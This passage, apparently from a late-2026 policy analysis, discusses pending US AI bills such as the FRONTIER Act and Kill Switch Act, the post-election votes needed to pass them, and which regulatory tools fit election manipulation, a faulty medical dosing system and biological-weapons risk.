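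The November elections have moved Congress toward a federal floor for state AI laws. On November 19, Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's lead Democrat, published an outline of changes to the bill so that it would override only weaker state laws. Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that no bill text had followed. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the bill, had not signed on to the changes, which would also add disclosure and audits for AI that helps to build new models (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to their fourth-highest post, says he would reject a federal ceiling on state laws and is drafting his own testing and audit bill.

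Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They can pass a bill in the House on their own, but they would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. To override a veto by President Trump, who has dismissed calls to slow AI down as "negative forces", they would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. An AI law therefore probably needs some Republican support. Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz have drafted a bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar (The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*).

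Lieu wants the Kill Switch Act passed before the current Congress ends on January 3. Otherwise he will have to reintroduce it, and the FRONTIER Act would also need to be reintroduced. In an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question didn't separate fear of AI from anger about electricity bills, so the result is poor evidence of a mandate to address catastrophic risk.

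### Matching the designs to the three harms

Addressing election manipulation requires changes to election, advertising and platform law more than it requires a regulator of frontier models. None of the four proposals is aimed at it, and a power to stop models would be dangerous here because an official who switched off a popular chatbot in the last week of a campaign might distort the election more than the chatbot had. The evidence for requiring developers to let outsiders test their models for political slant is mixed, because chatbots can persuade people in experiments but no company is known to have slanted one. Researchers can begin such tests without a new law.

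The medical device regulator is already the right body to oversee the faulty dosing system. Legislators could amend medical device law to make vendors keep comparing patients' outcomes after a sale and record which model and version their product uses. Those records would also let agencies in different sectors pool their reports. The Kill Switch Act's threshold of ten deaths fits hidden failures better than California's definition, but most vendors earn far less than the $500 million that the bill requires. A sudden shutdown could itself harm patients, so it is sensible that the bill directs officials to consider moving users to a backup or an earlier version.

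Biological weapons call for both extending existing rules and adding new oversight. Congress could extend the existing rules on DNA orders to privately funded buyers, and the case for doing so doesn't depend on how much AI helps people make these weapons. Nobody in the American government now has a duty to check a developer's own tests of whether its model helps beginners make them, and that job needs new staff with legal access to the models. It doesn't require a new agency, since the FRONTIER Act would put the work under a new official in the Commerce Department. The same staff could oversee internal tests like the one that went wrong in July.

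The evidence doesn't yet settle whether developers should also need a license to release a model, because the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models was too small. If a larger trial found that current models help beginners a great deal, the case for licensing would be much stronger, especially for models whose weights the developer plans to publish.
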